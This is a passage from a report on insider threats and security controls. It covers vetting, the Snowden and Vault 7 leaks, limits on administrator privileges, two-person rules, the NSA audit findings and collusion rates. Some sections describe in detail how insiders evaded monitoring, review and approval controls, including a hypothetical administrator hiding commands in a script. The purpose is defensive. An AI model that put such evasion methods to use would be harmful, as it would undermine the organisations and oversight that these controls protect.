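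The last column is more useful, although continuing checks would not have caught everything in it. A search of American credit records would have missed an account in Beirut. Ding's outside work was easier to find because he had presented his company in public under his own name. Collins and colleagues recommend that employers ask staff to report business offers from competitors and get approval for any consulting. They also recommend that people with access to a lot of intellectual property report foreign travel and any contact with foreign organisations during it.

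Dishonest employees will leave things off the form, but the rule still helps because the employer can act on a false answer without proving a theft. If Google had learned in 2022 that Ding had concealed a senior post in Beijing, it could have suspended his access then and looked at his uploads a year and a half earlier than it did. The rule also makes reporting routine for honest staff, who might otherwise wonder whether an invitation to lecture is worth mentioning.

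### The case for clearances at AI companies

Some people who write about AI security want leading developers to vet staff much as governments vet people who handle secrets, mainly because the possible loss is so large. An AI company's most valuable files can fit on a few disks, and a competitor or hostile state that obtained them would save years of work. Collins and colleagues report that thefts of intellectual property for foreign beneficiaries cost victims four times as much, on average, as thefts for domestic ones. Stolen files and the people who took them are also hard to recover from abroad; Alzabarah, for example, was out of reach a day after Twitter questioned him.

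Governments can also get information that a company can't. Twitter reportedly learned that one of its engineers had become a target only when intelligence officials warned it. A company whose staff hold clearances has an established channel for such warnings and employees who may lawfully read them.

The proposal need not cover everyone. A company could reserve the deepest checks for the few dozen or few hundred people who can copy or change its most important models, and exempt the sales team. It should choose these people by what they can access rather than by seniority, because the people criminals bribed in the Coinbase case were support contractors. Alfozan's case, if the allegations are true, is harder for the proposal to address, because he had not been given access to the conference room and no system of permissions would have listed it under his name.

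### Objections: cost, talent and false confidence

A background investigation for a top-secret clearance costs the American government several thousand dollars and can take months. The fee is trivial for a company that could lose a model worth billions. The delay matters more, since an AI researcher with three offers will not wait half a year to start a job. Granting access in stages would reduce this problem, because a new engineer could start on less sensitive work during the investigation.

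The loss of talent is harder to avoid. American clearances normally require citizenship, which much of the AI field lacks. The research group MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a company that applied the government's rules unchanged would exclude many of the people it most wants, and some would go to work for its foreign rivals.

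Vetting may also create false confidence. Ames, Montes and Walker all held clearances. If managers assume a cleared colleague is safe, they may grant him wider permissions and look less closely at what he does with them, which could leave the organisation worse off than it was without vetting.

### Suspicion by nationality

The case files appear to support a focus on origin. In 22 of the 29 thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth. This was more common when a foreign organisation had taken part in the theft or known of it (16 of 18 cases) than when the insider had acted alone (5 of 11), though these counts add up to 21, not 22. Collins and colleagues suggest that a sense of duty to the country of birth can override loyalty to an employer.

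But the researchers chose these cases because the beneficiary was foreign, so an engineer who took his employer's designs to a rival across town could not appear among the 29. An employer also needs to know how likely a foreign-born employee is to steal, and the figures give only the share of thieves who were born abroad. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, 1,000 of them born abroad, and three people are secretly passing on its designs, two of them foreign-born. If the company dismissed everyone born abroad, it would lose 998 innocent people and still employ one of the three thieves.

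The record of espionage against the government is similar. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covers 173 people. According to the newsletter Secrecy News, the study found that divided loyalties had become a more common motive, but 65% of American spies were still native-born. A vetting system built around foreign birth would therefore have missed about two in three. Naturalised citizens do seem to be overrepresented, since they make up far less than 35% of the population, though part of that may reflect where investigators look.

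In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related offences connected with China. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases brought under the initiative, of which only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned academics who had not told universities or funding agencies about Chinese affiliations. Almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

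Several of the academic cases brought under the US Justice Department's China Initiative failed. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after an FBI agent admitted at trial to giving false information about him. The initiative also had successes, including the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to get engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting one of its engineers to lecture in China. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no bias in its decisions, but accepted that it had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting people with ties to China.

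The programme also affected people who had not been charged. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out as the programme was ending, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. A company that treats a whole group as suspects can expect members of that group to think about leaving too, and it may also lose its best source of warnings. Kriuchkov targeted the Tesla employee who reported him partly because the employee spoke Russian. If Tesla had kept Russian speakers off its network, Kriuchkov would have had to approach someone else, who might have agreed to help him.

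American law also generally forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin. An AI company can comply, and vet people more effectively, by asking everyone who will hold a given level of access the same questions about their outside jobs, anyone who has offered them money, and their contacts with foreign governments or competitors. A native-born engineer with an undeclared consultancy would then face more scrutiny than a Chinese colleague who discloses her yearly visits to her parents. Anyone who loses access on these grounds should be able to see the reasons and contest them before someone other than the investigator, since a relative's employer or an unexplained transfer often has an innocent explanation.

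## Limiting what system administrators can reach

Edward Snowden passed two background investigations before he copied classified documents in bulk from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Once he had his clearance, only the agency's access controls could limit what he read and took away. He was a system administrator for most of his time there. Least privilege is hard to apply to administrators because their job is to configure and override the systems everyone else uses.

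The fullest official account of Snowden's leak is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee relied on agency documents and on officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's colleagues. It did not interview Snowden or the colleagues itself, to avoid disturbing a future trial. The review is therefore a better source on how the NSA had set up its computers than on Snowden's character or motives.

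### What Snowden could read

From 2009, Snowden worked for Dell on contracts with the intelligence agencies, and in March 2012 he moved to an NSA support office in Hawaii. His work there included transferring large numbers of files between internal servers.

Snowden didn't need administrator rights to read most of what he took. The NSA kept documents on an internal site where analysts could discuss them, and officials told NPR for *Officials* (2013) that anyone with the right top-secret clearance could open them. The intelligence agencies had encouraged such sharing since the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they had failed to foresee partly because each didn't know what the others knew. According to SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it*, Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology director, said that Snowden's clearance gave him access to "the lion's share" of the material. Thousands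 of other employees held the same clearance. When White House officials asked Anderson in June 2013 whether there was another Snowden, he said he didn't know.

Snowden's administrator rights let him search other employees' personal network drives and copy what he found. Some of those drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another NSA job. Anderson said the rights also let him remove data from the network, which an ordinary user could not have done.

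Snowden got some of his access from colleagues, though how much is disputed. *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), an NSA memo to Congress, describes a civilian employee who let Snowden use his digital certificate to open material that the agency had denied to Snowden. The employee typed his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge. The employee lost his clearance and resigned.

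Reuters had earlier reported, from an unnamed source, that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins. He called that report "simply wrong", according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014). Euronews' *Edward Snowden defends revelations in online Q&A* (2014) quotes him as saying he never stole passwords or tricked "an army of co-workers". He made these denials in January 2014, before the NSA sent its memo. The House committee later said only that he had asked "several" colleagues. The memo is good evidence for one case, since the employee had admitted it to the FBI against his own interest, but no public evidence supports the figure of 20 or more.

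### How the copying passed for work

According to the House committee, Snowden began mass downloading on 12 July 2012. He used two ordinary programs, wget and DownThemAll, which the NSA provided so administrators could fetch large numbers of files over slow connections. He gave the programs lists of internal web addresses. Where the pages were numbered, he wrote a short script to collect them in order.

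Snowden first saved the files to his own network drive. A fellow administrator noticed that the drive held far more than most people's and asked him why. Snowden described a task consistent with his duties, and the matter went no further. The copying did not set off the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic, because his job involved moving large amounts of data. One official told NPR, in effect, that Snowden had been observed but was doing his job.

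Richard Ledgett, who led the NSA's response to the leaks, told Reuters in an interview carried by VOA that software meant to detect insiders might have stopped Snowden, but the agency had not finished installing it.

In the spring of 2013, Snowden became an intelligence analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and two auditors began checking his searches of intercepted communications. His supervisor there explains in The Cipher Brief's *Insider Threat Special Report Edward Snowden's Access to Secrets* that the auditors would not have noticed the theft, because Snowden was taking presentations and other documents stored outside the system they audited.

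### How the documents left the building

In late August 2012 Snowden asked for a different kind of workstation. The NSA's Hawaii office was replacing desktop computers with simple terminals connected to virtual computers on a server. To use up its stock of desktops, the office also let staff run the virtual computers on them. Snowden needed no special approval for this hybrid. The NSA logged everything people did on a normal desktop connected to its network, but the House committee found a loophole in the hybrid, whose details remain secret. The committee found no evidence that the NSA had known of the weakness.

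Snowden then moved the files to removable media. When he joined Booz Allen, his new desk did not have the hybrid workstation, so he drove twenty minutes to his old building after hours to use the one there, although his new job gave him no reason to go back.

Officials' estimates of how much Snowden took differ because they count different things. The committee says he removed more than 1.5 million documents, not counting 374,000 blank ones. Ledgett's figure of 1.7 million was for documents Snowden was believed to have accessed. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1 percent of the committee's total. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone. These figures don't show how many documents other governments hold.

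### How the NSA found out

On 15 May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks' medical leave, and on 19 May he flew to Hong Kong. His leave ended on Friday 31 May. Booz Allen began looking for him on Monday 3 June and reported him to NSA security on Wednesday 5 June, the day the *Guardian* published its first article from the documents. Snowden named himself as the source on 9 June. If the July 2012 downloads were his first harmful act, he was detected nearly eleven months later, through his absence from work and the *Guardian* article.

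The July date also matters to the argument about his motives. In June 2012 Snowden received a reprimand after copying a senior executive into an email quarrel about a faulty software update. The House Intelligence Committee's press release *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) called him a "disgruntled employee" who began illegal downloading two weeks later. It pointed out that he had named congressional testimony in March 2013 as his "breaking point", eight months after the downloads began. Emptywheel's *Working Thread HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016), a blog post attacking the committee's review, points out that Snowden has said the July downloads were part of transferring documents for work.

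Snowden says he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance. He told an audience at Harvard that he had raised his concerns internally and "they got nowhere", according to the Harvard Gazette, and that he went to the press as a last resort. The House Intelligence Committee found no record that he had complained about the legality or morality of surveillance. Snowden rejected the committee's report on Twitter, and The Intercept quoted him in its headline, *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016). The journalist Barton Gellman, who had received documents from Snowden, called the committee's summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest" in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*.

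### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee, whom it did not name, had stolen them in spring 2016 from the network where the agency's programmers built the tools. The report became public after it was introduced as evidence in a court case and a senator obtained a redacted copy, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office.

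The CIA's controls on this network were weaker than the NSA's. Users shared administrator passwords, so anyone who knew one had an administrator's powers. The CIA had not divided most of the tools into compartments, each open only to the people working on that project. Old data stayed available indefinitely. The network had no effective controls on removable media, and nobody monitored what users did.

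The task force therefore could not determine how much data had been stolen, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had received the files and kept them secret.

The network met all the agency's security requirements at the time. The CIA let the groups that ran such networks set many of their own rules because the groups wanted speed and special functions, and this group had put building tools ahead of protecting them. A folder called Gold, which held the finished versions of the tools, was better protected. The task force believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, though the folder's size, as well as its protection, would have made it harder to copy.

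Prosecutors identified the thief as Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had worked on the tools. They said he kept a way into a server after managers removed his administrator rights, used it to copy backup files, and then deleted logs of his activity. Schulte denied being the source. The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials* reports that his first trial, in 2020, ended in a mistrial on several espionage charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022 of espionage, computer hacking and lying to the FBI, and the judge mostly upheld the verdict a year later, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). In February 2024 he was sentenced to 40 years in prison for these and other crimes. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case* calls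 this the longest sentence for leaking defence information outside traditional spying.

### Fewer administrators, with rights that expire

Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* reports that the NSA had at least 1,000 system administrators in 2013. It also says that the technology company Unisys discovered it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and cut them to fewer than 15. Cuts like this increase the remaining administrators' workload and make users wait longer for repairs. A system may stay down overnight because the one person who understands it is asleep.

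Without administrator rights, Snowden could not have searched colleagues' drives and, according to Anderson, could not have removed data from the network. But he would have lost those rights only if he had been among the administrators cut. Anderson said that the NSA had reduced its privileged users by 30%. If an agency makes a cut of that size without knowing whom to distrust, any given administrator has a 70% chance of keeping those rights. Schneier recounts in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* that auditors could not confirm such reductions in 2016 because the NSA no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count privileged users. The CIA would first have had to replace its shared passwords with personal accounts, because it could not cut the number of administrators without knowing who they were.

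An organisation can also grant administrator rights for one task and withdraw them when it ends. This would have blocked the step prosecutors described in Schulte's case, where he used access that should already have been removed. It might also have restricted Snowden after he changed jobs. He left one post on a Friday and started the next on the Monday, and his Booz Allen supervisor guesses that the NSA therefore did not revoke all his old rights. If his permission to use the old workstation had expired that weekend, he could not have used it on his after-hours visits. But he had already been copying files for more than eight months. Expiry would have done little to stop him during that period, because moving files was a regular part of his job and managers would have kept renewing the permission.

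Temporary rights cause the most difficulty in an emergency. The update that led to Snowden's quarrel had crashed servers and cut several NSA sites off from the network. An administrator cannot wait until morning for approval to fix a failure like that. The organisation needs someone on call to approve requests, or an emergency account that works at once and alerts a manager whenever anyone uses it.

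### Maintaining a system without reading its contents

An administrator who backs up a file or moves it to another server does not usually need to read it. If the organisation encrypts its files and another team controls the keys, the administrator can still do both jobs but cannot read the contents. This protection fails if the server holds the keys where the administrator can reach them, because he can then decrypt the files.

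Limiting what administrators could read would have made the personal drives that Snowden searched, and the backups in Schulte's case, much less useful to them. It would not have protected the NSA's shared site, because Snowden could open those documents as an ordinary reader. To protect that site, the NSA had to limit what every user could read, for example by tagging each document with the groups whose work required it. The compartments that the CIA lacked would have served the same purpose by letting a programmer copy only his own project. Neither measure helps when a colleague lends his certificate, as the NSA employee did.

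The NSA already separated some of these powers. Analysts who could search intercepted communications did not normally receive administrator rights, because one person with both would have "the keys to the kingdom", as the supervisor put it in The Cipher Brief. The *Washington Post* reported in 2014 that Snowden had given it about 160,000 intercepted conversations, so Anderson's 2013 statement that Snowden had not reached the intercepts themselves now looks wrong, or at least too confident.

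Separation slows repairs, because an administrator who cannot open a damaged file may need its owner's help to diagnose the problem. If the other team loses a key, the file cannot be recovered. Compartments also slow analysts, who may not know that a useful document exists in someone else's area. Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, told NPR that the agency had to both share information quickly and protect it. One possible compromise, based on the CIA's Gold folder, is to put the strictest limits on the small part of a collection that would do the most harm if it leaked.

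### Keeping administrators away from their own logs

An organisation can protect logs from the administrators of the machines that produce them by having each machine send its log entries immediately to a separate system, where those administrators have no right to change or delete anything. If an administrator then wipes the log on his own machine, the copy survives and the gap looks suspicious. If the CIA had done this, Schulte could not have erased the evidence of his copying in the way prosecutors described.

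The organisation has to pay for the second system and for staff who run it and do not report to the same administrators. Daily work slows only slightly if administrators can still read the entries, which they need to find faults.

This measure would probably have changed less at the NSA. The House committee did not accuse Snowden of altering logs in its published findings, and Ledgett said investigators had worked out about 98% of the scope of what Snowden accessed. The agency needed to close the loophole in the hybrid workstations to make the log complete. Even a complete log would have shown an administrator moving files, which was his job.

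## Requiring two people for privileged actions

Administrators need wide access to do their work, but a two-person rule can stop them from using the most dangerous parts of it alone. The rule has three versions (presence, approval and review), which people often call by the same name although they stop different things.

### Presence, approval and review

Under a presence rule, a second authorised person watches the whole action, in the same room or on a shared screen, and can stop it partway through. She cannot see what a program does without showing it on screen, or anything that happens while she looks away.

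Under an approval rule, the second person agrees to a request before the first person gets access. She sees who is asking, for which system, for how long and for what stated reason, but not what he does with the access afterwards.

Under a review rule, one person prepares a change but cannot put it into effect. A second person reads the change, and a system then applies exactly the version she approved. She sees every line but may not foresee how the change will interact with the rest of the system. Review works only for changes. Copying a secret file changes nothing, so there is no draft for a colleague to read.

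### One administrator's request

Marcus looks after the servers at the firm where Ruth and Owen work. He asks for 30 minutes of administrator rights to update the customer database. The update is genuine, but he also wants to copy the customer list and create a hidden account for later use. His colleague Leila is the second person.

If the firm has a presence rule, Leila sits beside Marcus while he works. If she knows the database well enough to recognise a command that copies the whole customer list, she will probably notice him typing it. He can more easily hide the commands that create the hidden account, by putting them in the middle of a 300-line update script that finishes running in two seconds.

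If the firm has an approval rule, Leila sees Marcus's request for half an hour of access to the customer database to install the monthly update. Everything in the request is true, so she approves it. Marcus then copies the list and creates the account, and the log shows that a colleague authorised his access. Leila could have stopped him only if no update had been due, or if she had asked why a five-minute job needed half an hour.

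If the firm requires a second person to review scripts, Marcus sends his to Leila, and she finds the lines that create the account. He can't copy the customer list by hand either, because the firm's deployment system runs the approved script and he never logs in to the database. He might still evade her review by writing a script that downloads a second file from a server he controls, then changing that file after she approves the script. Leila should refuse any script that fetches code she has not read.

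When the database crashes for no known reason, Marcus has to try one thing after another, so he cannot write a script in advance for review. The firm could instead let him log in on condition that Leila approves the session and watches on a shared screen until he finishes. It would probably do best to require review for planned changes, a second person watching live work on its most sensitive systems, and approval alone where a mistake would do little harm.

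### Nuclear weapons and the Navy's cipher keys

The American armed forces developed the presence rule for nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s they did not allow anyone to be alone with one. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre had to turn keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Each member of a pair also had to be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step, a condition the CERT handbook also sets for businesses.

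Requiring a second person to be present works unusually well for nuclear weapons, because crews handle them by following a written checklist and the watcher knows what the next step should be. An administrator looking for a fault has no such checklist, and much of the work happens inside a computer, where the watcher sees only what appears on the screen.

After the spy John Walker was arrested in 1985, the US Navy adopted a similar rule for cryptographic keys, the secret settings that let cipher machines encrypt and decrypt messages. Under "two-person integrity", nobody may have access to the most sensitive keys alone. Sailors store them behind two combination locks, and nobody knows both combinations. When the keys are out of the safe, two authorised people must keep each other and the keys in view. A review rule would not have stopped a man from copying key lists, which was the threat here.

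### The NSA's promises after Snowden

In July 2013, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's leaks, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter announced a "two-man rule" for the NSA's administrators. According to Fox News, he told a conference in Aspen that they must now work with a colleague when they opened sensitive, compartmented intelligence. In December, Richard Ledgett promised "two-person control" of every place where someone could access data, VOA reported. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes the system as one in which nobody can reach sensitive information unless another employee approves. That system requires a second person's approval, whereas the rule Carter described required a second person's presence.

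A colleague who had to watch Snowden copy files for months might have asked what they were for, while one who only approved his requests would probably have seen nothing unusual in them.

The two-person measure that auditors later examined was narrower than either promise. It covered the data centres and machine rooms that house the NSA's servers and storage. An administrator working from his desk, as Snowden apparently did, doesn't enter those rooms.

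### The audit of seven security measures

The NSA called its response to the leaks "Secure the Net". In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the programme's 40 measures. Congress required an independent check, which the Defense Department Inspector General carried out between January and July 2016. The auditors chose seven measures that they thought were most relevant to the risk from insiders and from staff with privileged access. They visited four sites, in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina, but did not choose them at random, so their findings may not apply to every NSA site. A heavily redacted version of the audit became public in June 2017.

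| Measure | Judgement | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Implemented | The NSA defined tiers of privileged access according to the task |
| Count of system administrators | Implemented | It sorted them into three tiers and removed rights from people who did not need them |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented | Staff followed a consistent process for authorising entry, but three of the four sites had unlocked server racks |
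| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented | It did not cover all the high-risk administrators |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively implemented | The NSA had no reliable starting figure, and the number later rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effectively implemented | The NSA had no reliable starting figure, and the number later rose |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively implemented | It did not cover everyone with privileged access |

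The unlocked racks were in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. A two-person rule at the door controls who enters the room, but if the racks are unlocked, either person sent in to repair one server can also reach the machines next to it. The entry log will show only a legitimate visit. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* reports that the auditors recommended new key-management procedures.

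Two-stage authentication requires an administrator to prove his identity in at least two separate ways, such as with a password and a physical token. The NSA had begun requiring it for the administrators it considered most dangerous, but officials admitted that they had no formal process for deciding which people in the second tier to include. Leaving people out also weakens any two-person rule that software enforces. The software can check only that two accounts took part, so a person who can log in as a colleague counts as two people, as Ruth did when she used Owen's password.

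The lost spreadsheet was only one problem with the NSA's figures for privileged users. The agency recorded its reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013. According to its deputy chief information officer, it had removed privileged access from an arbitrary group of users, who then had to justify by email why they needed it back. Other users kept their access without reapplying. The auditors said the NSA should have used the resulting count, its first usable one, as a starting point for cuts, but the agency reported the exercise as a reduction. Once a formal enrolment process began, the number of privileged users rose steadily.

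Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the staff who may use removable media to move data on or off a system. Their number mattered especially because Snowden had carried files out on such media. The NSA had kept the list of agents by hand, and the list became corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 the agency made all agents reapply. By March it had received fewer requests than its earlier estimate of the number of agents. It called the difference a reduction, although officials acknowledged they could not substantiate the estimate. The number of approved agents then grew throughout the following year.

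The journalist Marcy Wheeler, whom Schneier quotes, raised the possibility that an adversary had made both lists unusable. The published audit offers no evidence for this, and people also lose hand-kept lists by accident. Either way, an organisation that doesn't know who its administrators are can't tell whether a two-person rule covers them all.

The NSA's chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, called the agency's progress "a good news story". He said the NSA had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and could not eliminate every insider risk. The auditors accepted both points but objected that the NSA had never defined what would count as completing a measure. Staff had written some of the internal completion reports after declaring the work complete. In a statement to FCW's *Watchdog*, the agency also cited the complexity of its computer systems. Urgency reasonably excuses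 the confusion of summer 2013, but it does little to excuse racks being unlocked three years later.

### Later findings on two-person access

In July 2018, the NSA's inspector general published an unclassified version of the office's half-yearly report to Congress for the first time. Nextgov reported that one of the report's significant outstanding findings was that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA (2018) said in a press statement that management had agreed with all the inspector general's recommendations.

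The finding was still in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* three years later, in the edition for April to September 2021, alongside findings about inaccurate security plans and removable media that staff had not properly scanned for viruses. The report for the same months of 2022, nine years after the promise, repeated all three findings word for word.

A one-line finding does not give the number of sites or the kind of failure. Staff may have been entering machine rooms alone, or going in pairs and filling in the log badly. Repeated wording can also mean that an office copied last year's text. But inspectors continued to class the problem as significant at an agency with a large budget and an obvious reason to fix it. At a smaller organisation, too, announcing a two-person rule may not be enough to make staff follow it.

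### Code review and production access at Google

Software companies can enforce a two-person rule more reliably than a machine-room manager can, because a computer can block an action until a second person approves it. Google has published unusually detailed accounts of how it does this. Because these are the company's own accounts, they are better evidence of how the controls should work than of how often staff get around them.

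The first of its controls is mandatory code review, in which a second engineer must approve each change to a program. Review alone would not stop an engineer with access to the company's servers from skipping it and installing a private version of the program. According to Google's documentation, a system called Binary Authorization for Borg prevents this (Borg is the software that runs programs in Google's data centres). A central build system turns the reviewed code into a working program and records which code it used. Before Borg starts the program, another check compares that record with the policy for the service. If the policy requires reviewed code and the record does not show any, the program does not run.

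Some work needs direct access to production, the live systems that serve customers. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, describes how Google uses multi-party authorisation for this work. The system lets an engineer run a sensitive command or take on a powerful role only after a colleague approves the request.

The protection depends on what the colleague approves. If she lets Marcus join a group with full access to production, the control has all the blind spots of an approval rule. If she approves one command and can see its settings and target, she is close to reviewing the action itself. The book recommends such narrow requests where possible. It also describes a weakness that a rule for machine rooms does not have. If everyone uses the same type of centrally managed workstation, an attacker who can break into one may also be able to break into a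 colleague's and approve his own request from there. Google addresses this by requiring a further authorisation from a different kind of device, such as a phone.

### Approving without reading

An organisation with 50 administrators who each make ten requests a day has 500 requests to approve. If a colleague needs five minutes to judge each one properly, approvals take about 42 hours a day, the working time of more than five people. If the colleague has to watch half an hour of work for each request, they take 250 hours. Few managers will pay for that, so they give the job to people who already have other work and who learn to approve requests without judging them properly.

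Experience encourages approvers to accept requests without checking them closely. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, someone who approves everything will be right 99.99% of the time and will get no complaints about delays. Long changes are also harder to read carefully. SmartBear, a company that sells review software, studied about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco and advised against reviewing more than 400 lines at once, because reviewers found fewer defects in larger changes. Those defects were honest mistakes, whereas an insider can choose the length of his change and hide the harmful part where a tired reader is likely to skim.

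An organisation can reduce the load on approvers by requiring a second person only for actions that could do serious harm. It can also have someone independent re-examine a sample of approvals, or plant a few requests that any careful reader would refuse. A system should cancel an approval if the author edits the change afterwards. GitHub, a widely used service for storing and reviewing code, can do this, but a team has to switch it on.

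### Emergencies, managers and unqualified approvers

A two-person rule needs an emergency bypass, just as temporary administrator rights do. Google lets engineers override its check on unreviewed programs, but records the override and examines it afterwards. An insider may use a real emergency as cover, or cause a small outage to create one. Using the bypass should therefore alert people outside the requester's team, and the access should expire within hours. If a team uses the bypass every week, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow, and nobody will pay much attention to the alert when an insider misuses the bypass.

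Two-person approval is also weaker when the requester outranks the approver. If Leila reports to Marcus, rejecting his request means refusing the person who decides her pay. Google's engineers warn that approvers may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague, or anyone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team after granting it, and having someone independent audit some of the approvals. A simpler measure is to stop requesters from choosing their own approvers and to disqualify anyone who reports to the requester. A company with 200 engineers can do this easily, but a team of three may have no eligible approver left.

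Small teams also have few people who can judge the request. If Marcus is the firm's only database specialist, his approver may be the finance director, who can ask whether an update is due but cannot tell a harmless command from a harmful one. She still provides some protection, because Marcus must invent a reason and risk her checking it with the software supplier. But the firm should not count her signature as a review. It could pay an outside specialist to read the few changes that could ruin the firm.

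### An administrator who can switch the rule off

Software enforces a two-person rule only as long as nobody changes the setting, and the person who can change it is often an administrator. Ruth raised her payment limit for four minutes, and Marcus could turn off mandatory review for just as long. Sometimes he would not need to, because the rules that protect important code, including required reviews, do not by default apply to people with administrator permissions, according to GitHub's documentation. An organisation has to select another setting to apply the rules to them, so a team can believe it has a two-person rule when its administrators are exempt.

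An organisation can test whether its systems enforce the two-person rule by asking an administrator to try to push through a harmless change without approval. The 2016 auditors ran a similar test at the NSA, trying to open server racks themselves instead of relying on the agency's written procedures.

Somebody must be able to change the settings of the two-person rule, if only to repair them. The safest choice is a separate team that has no access to the systems the rule protects, with any change to the rule requiring two of the team's members and sending an alert to others. Marcus would then need two people on that team to remove the rule before he could work alone.

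## Estimating how often insiders work together

A two-person rule works only if the second person is honest, so its value depends on how easily a malicious employee can find a willing partner. Published collusion rates range from almost zero to about 70%, partly because researchers study different crimes and count different kinds of help.

### What counts as collusion

Suppose Marcus needs Leila's approval to copy the customer list. If she knows his plan and approves it for a share of the money, they are colluding and the approval rule fails. If a rival firm is paying Marcus without Leila's knowledge, he is colluding with an outsider, but she can still refuse his request.

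The rule can also fail without collusion. Marcus might tell Leila that he is testing a backup, and she might believe him. Or a criminal might threaten her children until she knowingly approves against her will.

Closer review helps against deception, and a discreet way to raise the alarm helps against threats. To judge how often collusion would defeat a two-person rule, an organisation needs to count the cases that involved at least two willing insiders. There are usually far fewer of these than cases in which the insider had any partner.

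### The figures

The table below draws on ACFE's 2026 survey, the 2009 edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide* and a 2012 Software Engineering Institute study of fraud in the US financial sector.

Two further studies come from nuclear security researchers, who examined other kinds of crime because there were few nuclear crimes to study. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), written for the research organisation RAND, covers 62 crimes, including bank thefts, armoured-car robberies and drug smuggling. *The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015), written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, covers 23 very large thefts and attempted thefts of cash, gold, gems and art.

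| Cases | Any willing partner | At least two willing insiders |
|---|---|---|
| ACFE: 2,054 frauds | 49% | About 24%, a rough estimate |
| Software Engineering Institute: 80 financial-sector frauds | 16% | About 5% |
| CERT: 77 insiders who stole or altered information for money | Two-thirds of those who stole information worked with outsiders | Almost half of those who altered information |
| CERT: 24 insiders who stole for business advantage | About half | Almost half |
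| CERT: 80 saboteurs | None listed | None listed |
| Hoffman and colleagues: 62 insider crimes | 44 (71%) | 20 (32%) |
| Lafleur and colleagues: 23 heists | Typically a team of 2 to 10 | 1 (4%) |

The 24% estimate is the product of two ACFE figures. More than one person took part in 49% of the frauds, and other employees made up 48% of the partners. Most of the rest were vendors (29%) or customers (11%). The true share could be higher, because a fraud with three or more perpetrators may involve both a vendor and a second employee.

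The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two perpetrators and $324,000 with three or more. Partners may help each other get past controls, but a large scheme may also need more people. The difference in losses probably inflates the survey's collusion rate, since a firm is more likely to pay for an investigation when it has lost a lot. The survey therefore misses small frauds by one person more often than large ones by a group.

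Collusion was least common in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada, and most common in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia. The rate for American employers is therefore probably below the worldwide 49%, though not necessarily as low as the 16% in the financial-sector study.

### Partners, dupes and hostages in the nuclear studies

Hoffman and colleagues found 32 crimes in which insiders worked with outsiders, 12 in which insiders worked only with one another, and 18 in which an insider acted alone. Eight of the 32 crimes with outsiders involved more than one insider, so 20 crimes in total involved at least two willing insiders.

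The researchers picked crimes that resembled a possible attack on a nuclear site, which favours large and organised ones, so these proportions don't describe insider crime in general. They dropped 22 of their original 97 incidents, mostly for lack of information, and another 13 because the victims, mostly banks and armoured-car companies, would not cooperate.

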